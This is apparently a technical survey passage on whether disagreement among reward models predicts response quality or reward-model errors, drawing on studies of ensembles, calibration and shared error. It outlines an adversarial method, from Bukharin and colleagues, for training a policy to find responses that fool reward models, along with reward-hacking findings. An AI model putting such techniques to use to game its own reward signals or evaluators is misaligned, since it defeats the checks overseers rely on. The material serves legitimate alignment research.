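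The advice about penalties is reasonable if most responses in training resemble the ordinary set. The claim about high uncertainty is less well supported, because the two sets differ in more than uncertainty. One came from a normal language model and the other from a policy trained to produce responses with a low R₂. Both reward models learned from the gold model's labels, so a response that the comparison model scores very low will usually have a low gold score. The wider spread of scores in the adversarial set can also raise the correlation by itself.

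A better test would look at ordinary responses with unusually high uncertainty. If the differences between the two scores are normally distributed, about 5% of ordinary responses should have a gap more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average, the threshold Bukharin and colleagues use to select adversarial examples by their weighted difference. The paper does not report whether these ordinary responses are bad. The overall correlation is consistent with a modest effect. If that 5% accounted for the entire correlation of −0.05, those responses would be about 0.4 standard deviations worse than the rest. That might be useful for choosing responses to check by hand, but it is far from the near-certain failures that the attack produced.

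The paper's ablation suggests that a large gap between the two reward models' scores is not enough for an attack to succeed. Under Bukharin and colleagues' strict criterion, an attack succeeds when the target model scores the response above the reference policy's average and the gold score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. The full method succeeded on 92.91% of training prompts, but only 16.41% when the two reward models had equal weights, so that the policy maximized R₁ − R₂. If this version also lacked the final filtering step, it should be compared with the full method's success rate without filtering, which was still much higher at 73.27%.

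Bukharin and colleagues weight the two models unequally because a policy rewarded for the plain difference can find responses that both models score highly, one much more highly than the other. Such a response has high uncertainty but may be perfectly good. Multiplying R₂ by 10 pushes the policy towards responses that the comparison model scores low. Without the threshold on R₁, success fell to zero, presumably because the policy could then earn a high reward with text that both models scored low. A high score from one model together with a very low score from another identified bad responses reliably, and this is a more specific signal than disagreement.

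This weakens the claim but does not refute it. The ablation gives success rates rather than correlations, and equal weights may also have produced smaller gaps. A test of disagreement alone would compare responses with equally large gaps from both versions of the attack.

Bukharin and colleagues treated high U as the sign that a response was out-of-distribution, without separately measuring how far the adversarial responses were from the reward models' training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured the cosine distance between a reward model's internal representation of a response and the average representation of examples from UltraFeedback, its training dataset. The responses came from policies trained by DPO with different values of β, which controls how strongly training holds a policy to its starting point. As β rose, responses moved closer to the training data while ensemble uncertainty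 went up. Distance and uncertainty each had a perfect rank correlation with β, which shows that the trends were consistent across the settings but not that the effects were large. High uncertainty therefore does not establish that a response is unfamiliar, though the adversarial responses probably were, given how they were made.

### Limits of the measurement

An estimate of spread from only two reward models is especially noisy. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the true spread varies between responses, with a standard deviation of half its mean. The gap between two models' scores would then correlate with quality only about half as strongly as the true spread does. With a very large ensemble, the correlation of −0.05 would become about −0.10, which still explains only 1% of the variance in quality. Using only two models can therefore explain part of the weak result, but probably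 not most of it.

The similarity of the two models may matter more. Both had the same base model, pairs and labels, so they could easily have learned the same mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response when all the reward models overrate it. The experiment does not test a more varied ensemble.

Pooling prompts is also a problem, because reward models disagree more on some prompts than on others, whatever the quality of the response. Banerjee and colleagues' ten identically trained reward models gave scores that ran from 1 to 20, and the median variance for accepted responses was 3.81 on chat prompts and 5.14 on safety prompts. A good answer to a safety prompt could therefore easily look more uncertain than a bad answer to a chat prompt.

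Differences like these can hide a relationship between uncertainty and quality within each prompt, or make one appear where none exists. If hard questions lead to both more disagreement and worse answers, the pooled correlation will be negative even when uncertainty cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question. Policy training depends mainly on comparing answers to the same question. RLOO, the algorithm Bukharin and colleagues used, compares each response's reward with the rewards of the others sampled for the same prompt, so anything common to all of them cancels. Correlations computed separately for each prompt would have been more informative about an uncertainty penalty.

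The gold model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, is also fallible. Bukharin and colleagues attacked it separately and found that it could reward long responses with nonsense in the middle. Human annotators judged 83% of these attacks successful, compared with 71% for the language model DeepSeek-R1 and only 24% for Llama 405B. The choice of judge can therefore greatly change the apparent quality of adversarial text. However, attacks did not transfer between the Nemotron reward models, so text written to fool an 8-billion-parameter model may not fool the gold model in the same way.

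Random noise in the gold score would make little difference to the result for ordinary responses. If half the variance in gold scores were noise, the correlation with real quality would be −0.07 instead of −0.05. Systematic errors are worse, because the two smaller models were trained on the gold model's labels and could have copied its biases. A response that all three models overrate then counts as a good response on which the models agree. In the geometric analysis of *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), such shared errors are also the ones that matter under optimisation when an ensemble weights its members equally.

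All these results come from one dataset of general assistant prompts and one family of 8-billion-parameter models. The correlation could differ for long mathematical solutions or code, where a fluent answer may be completely wrong.

### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with gold scores on ordinary responses. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* concluded that disagreement among ten reward models reflected meaningful differences in their learned preferences, but this finding is about the models, not the quality of the responses.

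Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) ran the closest test in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* They trained five preference models, which take two responses and output the probability that the first is better. Each model was trained on a separate share of the UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a language model acting as an oracle, so the ensemble is more varied than two models trained on the same pairs. The test covered 37,614 comparisons on 6,315 new prompts.

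The five models tended to disagree more when their average prediction was wrong. That prediction matched the oracle 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance between the models, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the highest. Variance had an AUROC of 0.670, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong prediction had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

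This does not contradict the −0.05, because a comparison can be hard to judge when both responses are excellent or both are terrible. Part of the effect arises because the models output probabilities, and a given difference in underlying scores changes a probability most when it is near one half. Close comparisons therefore tend to have high variance, and models are also most likely to get them wrong. The result is evidence that disagreement helps find mistaken rankings, but it leaves open whether disagreement identifies bad responses.

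Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies against each other. One wrote a response, and the other wrote an alternative that would make the preference models disagree as much as possible about the pair. The first policy was trained to keep this disagreement low. On new prompts, the ensemble's average variance rose from 0.0051 with the untrained policies to 0.0139 with the trained ones, but the share of comparisons it got wrong fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. The error rate may have been higher before training because two responses from the same untrained model are often almost equally good, so the ensemble can easily rank them in the wrong order.

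Disagreement still helped identify wrong comparisons in the trained policies' output. Formenti and colleagues set a variance threshold that a tenth of the untrained policies' comparisons exceeded. Of the trained policies' comparisons above that threshold, 29.7% were wrong, compared with 19.4% of all the trained policies' comparisons. The reported figures imply that roughly 44% of the untrained policies' comparisons above the same threshold were wrong. A threshold chosen on one policy's output may therefore correspond to a different error rate on another's.

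## Whether uncertainty predicts the reward model's mistakes

An uncertainty estimate that cannot identify bad responses might still identify wrong scores. Results from tests of this weaker claim range from discouraging to very favourable, but the definition of a mistake varies between tests. In some it is an inaccurate probability, in some it is a pair of responses ranked in the wrong order, and in one it is a predicted rating that differs from the real one.

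### An early negative result

The earliest of these tests is Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained ensembles on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Every member started from the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialized output layer, and could also be trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

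They first tried the ensembles on active learning, in which the model chooses the examples that people label. From every 16 randomly drawn comparisons, the method requested a label for the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most, and another chose the one whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Neither produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random, although a similar ensemble method had helped in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks in earlier work.

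The uncertainty estimates might have been poor, or random comparisons might have been about as informative as any others. To find out which, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability that people would prefer each summary. A single human choice doesn't reveal whether 55% or 95% of people would make it. They therefore trained an "oracle" on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities for part of the data. The error on a comparison was the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. If both give the first summary a 60% chance of being preferred, the error is zero, even though four labels in ten will favour the second. The error is large if the ensemble instead gives the first summary a 90% chance, although both still favour the same summary.

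Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models on held-out Reddit comparisons, which were in-distribution, and on summaries of news articles, which were not. They describe the correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error as fairly low in all cases. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at most 0.36 for one of 42. With a correlation of 0.36, one ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. The more uncertain of two comparisons would also have the larger error about 62% of the time, if variance and error were both normally distributed after a suitable rescaling.

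Gleave and Irving suggested that thousands of models might give good enough estimates, which looks optimistic. With three members, sampling noise gives the estimated variance a relative error of 100%. With 42 members the error is only 22%, so the larger ensemble has already removed most of the noise. If noise explains the whole rise from 0.25 to 0.36, a rough calculation puts the limit for an unlimited number of members at about 0.37. Going higher would require members that differ in more useful ways. Gleave and Irving also suspected that their models were too alike, since all of them came from one pretrained model.

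Ensemble disagreement can predict errors on familiar data better in world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, than in reward models. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and error for predictions one step ahead on in-distribution data, but this fell to about 0.20 for predictions 11 to 15 steps ahead. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 near the training data and 0.03 for random actions further away. However, world models have an easier target, because they learn from what actually happened and not from people's inconsistent choices.

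The summarisation result is also limited because the task was narrow, the models were small by current standards, and the labels came from another reward model. Human annotators may have habits that are harder to learn, which could cause errors that the oracle test did not include.

### Good calibration with uninformative uncertainty

Gleave and Irving's ensembles gave poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty, but their predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall, meaning that they matched observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model gives one response a 70% probability of winning a comparison, that response should win about 70% of such comparisons.

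A reward model can be calibrated even when many of its individual predictions are wrong. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction gives the first response a 70% chance of winning in each of 1,000 comparisons. The true chance is 70% in 500 of them, 90% in 250 and 50% in the other 250. The first response will win about 350 + 225 + 125 = 700 times, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, yet half its predictions are off by 20 percentage points. An informative estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be higher for those 500 comparisons. Calibration doesn't test for this because it depends on the ensemble's average predictions and not on its variances, so shuffling the variances among the 1,000 comparisons would leave it unchanged.

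A model can even be calibrated because it has learned little about which responses people prefer. If the two responses appear in random order, a model that always gives the first one a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated. The 417-million-parameter models agreed with human labellers on only 62% of the Reddit test comparisons, and a model with accuracy that low can be well calibrated if most of its predictions are close to 50%.

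Aleatoric uncertainty may explain why selecting comparisons with predicted probabilities near 50% did not help active learning. When people are evenly split on a comparison, another label gives the model almost no information. Gleave and Irving found that aleatoric uncertainty varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to hide epistemic uncertainty.

### Confident mistakes in *RewardUQ*

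*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compared four kinds of uncertainty estimate on much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Each method assigns a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which give the interval r ± βu. A prediction about a pair of responses counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap.

The two answers about the South African president have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. If their uncertainties are 0.3 and 0.4, then with β = 2 the intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from −0.3 to 1.3. They don't overlap, so the model ranks the first answer higher with confidence. Within these intervals, the gap between the rewards can be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.9. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is therefore between 0.52 and 0.95.

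The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly and confidently, and the confident-false rate is the share that it ranks wrongly and confidently. *RewardUQ* combines the two in a ranking score:

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{w+\alpha(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w)+\alpha w}$$

CT and CF are the two rates, w is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and α is 0.2 in the main results. With α at 0, the score would compare only how often correct and incorrect predictions are confident. A higher α gives more credit for accuracy, with consequences that an invented test of 1,000 pairs makes clear:

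| | Correct and confident | Wrong and confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative uncertainty | 400 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 0.42 |
| Uninformative uncertainty | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 0.20 |
| Always confident | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 0.40 |
| Always confident, more accurate | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 0.62 |

A high ranking score does not show that a reward model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. A model that assigns high confidence to every input scores nearly as well as one with a useful uncertainty estimate, and a more accurate model that doesn't estimate uncertainty scores higher than both.

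The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the language model did much better when it had already been through reward-model training on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. The reward-trained starting models raised both overall accuracy and the confident-true rate, so the gain in the ranking score came partly from better rankings. The score improved less and less as models grew larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

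The framework also checks the calibration of the probability bounds. It groups similar predictions and adds to the calibration error only when the observed frequency falls outside the group's average bounds. For two of the starting models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, this error was below 0.01 for every method. This suggests that the bounds were not too narrow, but a method could also achieve a low error with bounds too wide to be useful. For example, bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would give zero error.

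All these tests measured pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs come from existing tests of chat, safety, coding and mathematics. RewardBench comes from a different source than the training data, so this is not a clean in-distribution test, though most of the responses are ordinary assistant answers. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training because the many other settings involved could obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a better ranking score leads to a better policy.

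### Evidence that low uncertainty means fewer mistakes

Lou and colleagues tested URM, which predicts a spread of ratings, and URME, an ensemble of three such models, on about 2,000 held-out validation prompts. When they removed responses whose uncertainty was above a threshold, the models were more accurate at ranking the preferred response above the rejected one. This in-distribution test of pairwise accuracy supports using uncertainty to decide which rankings to trust.

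But accuracy can rise in this way even if the filter doesn't identify any wrong scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even correct scores agree with only 55% of labels when two responses' scores differ by 0.2, compared with 95% when they differ by 3. Removing close comparisons therefore raises accuracy by leaving labels that are easier to predict. URM's spread reflects how much ratings vary, so some of its benefit may come from avoiding responses that people disagree about.

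Lou and colleagues also compared uncertainty on ordinary conversations with uncertainty on multiplication problems, which they used as out-of-distribution data. Both models were much more uncertain about the multiplication. In one example, the response to 21,343 × 39,414 is 841,213,002, which is correct, as are the answers in the paper's other two examples. The high uncertainty therefore indicated that the response was of an unfamiliar kind, or one the model could not check, but not that it was bad.

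Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, found a similar pattern in pairwise accuracy with a different method. Their model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the problem of arbitrary offsets. Its final layer gives higher uncertainty to pairs further from the training data. They trained it on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference and evaluated it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. They treat both benchmarks as out-of-distribution, and the model was consistently more uncertain on them than on HelpSteer2-Preference.

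Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶ respectively. The p-values are this small largely because each benchmark has thousands of pairs. If they come from correlations across individual pairs, those correlations are only about −0.20 and −0.22. Given the model's accuracy, correlations of that size would mean that a randomly chosen wrong ranking is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one about 68% of the time on RewardBench and 64% on RM-Bench.

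This relationship probably exists partly because some comparisons are hard for any model. When Xu and colleagues sent 719 RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the whole evaluation took 540 seconds when they chose the pairs with the highest uncertainty and 361 seconds when they chose pairs at random. So a reward model's uncertainty can help find difficult comparisons even when the difficulty has little to do with gaps in its training data.

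Pan and colleagues report the most favourable results, from the only one of these tests that compares single scores with ratings. They ranked responses by uncertainty in the in-distribution test sets of three datasets, then measured the squared error of the predicted ratings on the least uncertain half. UARM, their model that predicts a range of ratings, had an error of 0.383 on UltraFeedback, compared with 1.481 for a plain model on a random half. The errors were 0.013 compared with 0.173 on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and 0.387 compared with 0.611 on HelpSteer.

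The improvement on UltraFeedback is smaller than it looks. Pan and colleagues also report R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. Dividing the error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the actual ratings in each selected half:

| UltraFeedback responses | Squared error | Variance of ratings | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, plain model | 1.481 | 3.39 | 44% |
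| Least uncertain half, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.949 | 2.41 | 39% |
| Least uncertain half, full ensemble | 0.473 | 1.29 | 37% |
| Least uncertain half, UARM | 0.383 | 1.86 | 21% |

The ensemble's error was about two thirds lower than the plain model's, but the ratings in its selected half also varied much less, which made them easier to predict. Relative to that variation, the ensemble's predictions were only slightly better. UARM achieved a real improvement on this measure too, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of its uncertainty estimate, because UARM and the plain model may predict ratings with different accuracy even on the same responses. A cleaner test would compare UARM's error on the half of responses it was least uncertain about with its error on a random half.

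The narrower range of ratings also means that the methods tended to exclude responses with unusual ratings. The variance alone does not show whether these responses were mostly bad, mostly excellent or a mixture.

### The results on a common scale

For pairs of responses, the discouraging and favourable results are close. In Gleave and Irving's best case, the more uncertain of two comparisons has the larger error about 62% of the time. The corresponding estimates for Xu and colleagues are 64% and 68%, and Formenti and colleagues' in-distribution test of five preference models gave 67%. A signal of this strength fits both the earlier and later descriptions. Gleave and Irving called their signal weak because they measured how much of the error it explained, while later papers emphasise that accuracy falls as uncertainty rises.

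The remaining gap may come from different definitions of a mistake. Gleave and Irving's measure excludes the randomness of individual labels, whereas pairwise accuracy counts every ranking that disagrees with the recorded preference as a mistake. Close comparisons produce many such disagreements, so an uncertainty estimate that partly detects closeness does better when judged against pairwise accuracy. The test distribution seems to matter less here, because the estimates for RewardBench and Formenti and colleagues' familiar data are almost the same.

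A signal of this strength finds only some of the mistakes. Suppose a reward model ranks a fifth of all pairs wrongly, and its uncertainty is higher for a wrong ranking than for a correct one 67% of the time. If uncertainty is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the most uncertain tenth of pairs will contain about a fifth of the mistakes. Around six in ten of those pairs will be ranked correctly.

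An uncertainty estimate may also work less well on single scores than on pairs, and a penalty usually adjusts single scores. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested this with language models that simulate users. The same measure of disagreement identified invalid estimates with an AUROC of 0.87 when the models estimated differences and about 0.71 when they estimated absolute levels. For reward models trained on preference pairs, the offsets that Banerjee and colleagues measured can make errors in single scores even harder to identify. UARM doesn't have these offsets because it learns from ratings, so its results may not carry over to models trained on preferences.

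None of these measures shows whether a score was too high or too low. A reward model could make larger errors on uncertain responses while overrating them as often as it underrates them. Its uncertainty would then predict mistakes but have no correlation with quality, so these findings are compatible with the correlation of −0.05 that Bukharin and colleagues reported. The findings also don't show whether penalizing uncertainty would mainly correct inflated scores or lower scores that were already too low.

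## Why low disagreement says little about quality

Four things could explain why the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 for ordinary responses. First, disagreement depends on errors in the scores, not on quality itself. Second, reward models can share errors. Third, ordinary responses may vary too little in uncertainty. Fourth, a small ensemble measures uncertainty imprecisely. Researchers have measured shared errors and the benefit of larger ensembles, though mostly in other settings. The evidence for the first and third explanations is mainly algebra.

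### Confidence is not approval

Write the score that reward model j gives a response as r_j = q + e_j, where q is the response's quality and e_j is the model's error. The mean score of K models is then q plus their mean error ē. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around that mean, is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j-\bar r)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j-\bar e)^2$$

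A response's quality contributes equally to every model's score, so it cancels when we calculate the disagreement between models. Suppose four models score an excellent answer 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and a terrible one −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9. The disagreement is 0.005 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two answers, although their mean scores of 2 and −2 can.

Disagreement could still be related to quality if the models' errors differed more on bad responses than on good ones. That is plausible for garbled text, but there is little reason to expect it for ordinary answers. Every preference pair contains one preferred and one rejected response, so a reward model trains on equal numbers of both.

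Very bad and very good answers may both be rare in the data, and the models may disagree more about both. In an extreme case, disagreement might grow with the square of a response's distance from average quality. If quality is distributed symmetrically, its correlation with disagreement would be zero, even though quality completely determines disagreement. Penalizing disagreement would lower the rewards of both the best and the worst answers.

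The result from Bukharin and colleagues fits this explanation but does not confirm it, because the other three causes could also produce a correlation near zero. A direct test would check whether, among ordinary responses with the same mean score, those with more disagreement had lower gold scores.

### Errors that reward models share

If all the models overrate a response by the same amount, their mean score rises but their disagreement does not. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab calculate how much of the error appears as disagreement and how much stays in the mean. Assume that each model's error has mean zero and variance σ² over the responses to a prompt, and that the correlation between two models' errors averages ρ across pairs of models. Assume also that no model has its own offset for the prompt, since such offsets would add to the disagreement.

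The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. K models have K variances of σ² and K(K−1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the mean error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\rho\right)$$

Expanding the square in the formula for D gives the average squared error minus ē². The first has an expected value of σ² and the second of Var(ē), so the expected disagreement is

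$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,(1-\rho)$$

The two quantities add up to σ², so any error that does not cause disagreement remains in the mean score. For four models with σ² = 1:

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
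| 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

When ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.9, disagreement falls to an eighth of its previous level, but the variance of the mean error more than doubles. Anyone who judged the two ensembles by disagreement would therefore trust the worse one.

The effective number of models, K/(1 + (K−1)ρ), is the number of models with independent errors whose mean score would be equally accurate. For positive ρ it never exceeds 1/ρ, so when ρ is 0.55, the mean score of even a thousand models is less accurate than that of two models with independent errors.

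Disagreement can be useful even when errors are highly correlated. If ρ is the same for all responses and only σ² varies, a response with twice the expected disagreement also has twice the expected squared error in its mean score. Disagreement then still ranks responses correctly by expected error, although it understates the size of the error.

Ranking responses by disagreement fails when the models' shared error varies separately from their individual errors. Model j's error is e_j = c + v_j, where c is common to all the models and v_j is specific to model j. The expected disagreement depends only on the variance of v_j. If padded answers have a large c and an ordinary v_j, disagreement cannot distinguish them from accurately scored answers.

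*Wrong Together* found that disagreement among simulated users was good at identifying invalid estimates of differences, even though the users shared 58% of their error variance. One likely reason is that 65% of the shared error was constant across countries, and a constant error cancels when the models estimate a difference between two countries. Similarly, if reward models make the same error on every response to a prompt, it does not affect how they rank those responses. Shared errors are harmful only when they favour some responses to a prompt over others.

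### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation based only on the models' scores can recover the shared error. Take any function h of the response that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add it to quality and subtract it from every model's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e'_j = e_j - h$$

Each score is the same as before, because q′ + e′_j = q + e_j, so the disagreement between the scores is also the same. But the quality has changed by h and the mean error by −h. Two situations with different quality can therefore produce the same scores, and no statistic computed from those scores can distinguish them. The condition that h averages zero only keeps the mean error at zero.

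Four scores near 2 for a padded answer could mean that its quality is 2, or that its quality is 0 and every model overrates it by about 2. Adding more models with the same bias would only produce more scores near 2.

Even when averaged over many responses, disagreement can be the same for models with small errors and models with large, correlated errors. Four models with σ² = 0.1 and independent errors have an expected disagreement of 0.075, and so do four models with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9. But the variance of the mean error is 0.025 in the first case and 0.925 in the second, 37 times as large. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports that ten reward heads on one language model still disagreed. This shows that the heads were not identical, but it doesn't show that their shared error was small.

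Separating quality from shared error requires either outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks answers, or an assumption about the errors. Assuming that the errors are independent would solve the problem mathematically, but that assumption is itself in doubt.

A similar limit applies to yes-or-no judgements. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true. When two models agree that a claim is true, they may both be wrong, and nobody can tell without knowing the right answer. But some shared mistakes can be detected by using two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake.

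Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct pair of answers.

The method would be hard to apply to ordinary reward models. Their scores always rank two responses consistently, and they have no natural threshold for accepting a response. To find a contradiction, someone would have to construct responses that cannot all deserve high scores.

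### How much error models share

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of four reward models from three model families on responses from two small language models. The effective number of independent reward models was about 1.5, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.55. In a separate test with two reward models, they fitted a correlation of 0.65.

These figures may be too high because Afrin and Shihab measured quality with a stronger reward model, which also makes errors. If its score is q + η, where η is its error, subtracting that score from each ensemble member's score gives e_j − η instead of the member's true error e_j. The same η appears in every result, so noise in the stronger model looks exactly like an error that the ensemble shares.

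The effect could be large. In the two-model test, the fitted error variance was 0.84 and the covariance about 0.55. If noise in the stronger model contributed 0.3 to both the variance and the covariance, the real error correlation would be 0.46 instead of 0.65.

Two independent measures of quality would solve this, because their noise would not be correlated. Such measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidates, both larger reward models but from different families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two models tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders. This makes it very difficult to say how much error an ensemble's members share on ordinary conversation.

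In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used data with 100 human labels per item instead of relying on a single stronger model. Nine language models from seven families judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the correlation was 0.44, equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

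Ambiguous items explain only part of this. On items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges still provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges would. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46.

The panel was more accurate when all nine judges agreed. They agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while the panel's answer was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge disagreed. But if the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the items on which they all agreed, so their agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

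These figures imply some disagreement in about nine in ten of the panel's mistakes and six in ten of its correct answers. Kohli's results are about whether a judgement was correct, so they do not show that the judges disagreed more about bad responses. The judges were also general-purpose language models, which may have less in common than two reward models trained from the same starting point on the same pairs.

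### Where shared errors come from

One source is the training data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide the variance of a model's prediction into a part due to the random seed and a part due to the dataset D:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(r \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}[r \mid D]\big)$$

An ensemble whose members train on the same data with different seeds estimates only the variation in scores that comes from the seed, and only for that dataset. Suppose a preference dataset has only a dozen pairs of legal answers, and by chance the annotators favoured the longer answer in ten of them. Every member learns from the same skewed sample. Training on a new dataset might produce quite different scores, but the ensemble's disagreement does not reflect this.

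Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the gap with a simple simulated regression problem. They trained models on 20 datasets, with ten seeds each, to measure how much variance came from the training data and how much from the seed. A ten-member ensemble captured only the variance from the seed. In a region where the true function changed quickly, the members also made similar systematic errors while their disagreement stayed low. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which favours smoother functions, and recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

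Nobody appears to have measured this division for reward models, but the argument applies to Bukharin and colleagues' experiment, in which the two models differed only in the order of their training data. A gold model supplied the labels, so annotator disagreement was not a problem. But both models learned from the same limited set of pairs, and neither, with 8 billion parameters, could learn the parts of the 70-billion-parameter gold model's judgement that were too complex for a model of that size.

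Giving each ensemble member different data has helped only a little in tests. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* gave each member its own random half of the comparisons. Disagreement then tended to correlate slightly better with error, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of pairs of language models, first on the same examples and then on separate halves of them. The error correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of classifier and did not fall for the other. Shared training examples therefore contributed little to the error correlation in these tests, although the underlying language models were the same in both conditions.

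Shared pretraining is another likely source of correlated errors, which Gleave and Irving suspected but did not test. Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between classifiers built on models from the same family and 0.26 between those built on models from different families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05.

Using models from different families therefore reduces shared error but leaves most of it. Models from different developers still learn from much of the same public text, and some questions are hard for all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures common to every reward model in an ensemble, even when they varied the pretraining.

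### Too little variation in uncertainty

A correlation also depends on how much the two quantities vary. Height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall. Likewise, the uncertainty of ordinary responses may vary too little to show much of a relationship with quality. Bukharin and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, that uncertainty is informative when it is high but not when it is low.

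To see how far it can go, suppose that quality falls in a straight line as uncertainty rises, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line in both sets of responses. Let r be the correlation in the more varied set. If quality has a variance of 1 there, the line accounts for r² of it and the scatter for 1 − r². In the other set, the standard deviation of uncertainty is smaller by a factor s. The line's contribution shrinks to r²s² while the scatter stays the same, so the new correlation is

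$$r' = \frac{rs}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2s^2}}$$

Starting from a correlation of size 0.70, as in the adversarial set:

| Spread of uncertainty, relative to the adversarial set | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 1/2 | 0.44 |
| 1/4 | 0.24 |
| 1/10 | 0.10 |
| 1/20 | 0.05 |

Restricted range can therefore explain the whole drop only if uncertainty varies about a twentieth as much among ordinary responses as among adversarial ones. Bukharin and colleagues do not report these spreads, but a factor of 20 looks too large. Suppose the two models' scores for ordinary responses are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The size of the gap between them then has a standard deviation of about 0.38. For adversarial responses, that figure would have to be about 7.6, more than seven times the standard deviation of the ordinary scores themselves.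 A factor of four seems more realistic, and it would give a correlation of −0.24.

The assumption of equal slopes is also doubtful. In the adversarial set, a larger gap usually meant a lower score from the comparison model. Among ordinary responses, either model may give the higher score, so the slope should be flatter and could be zero.

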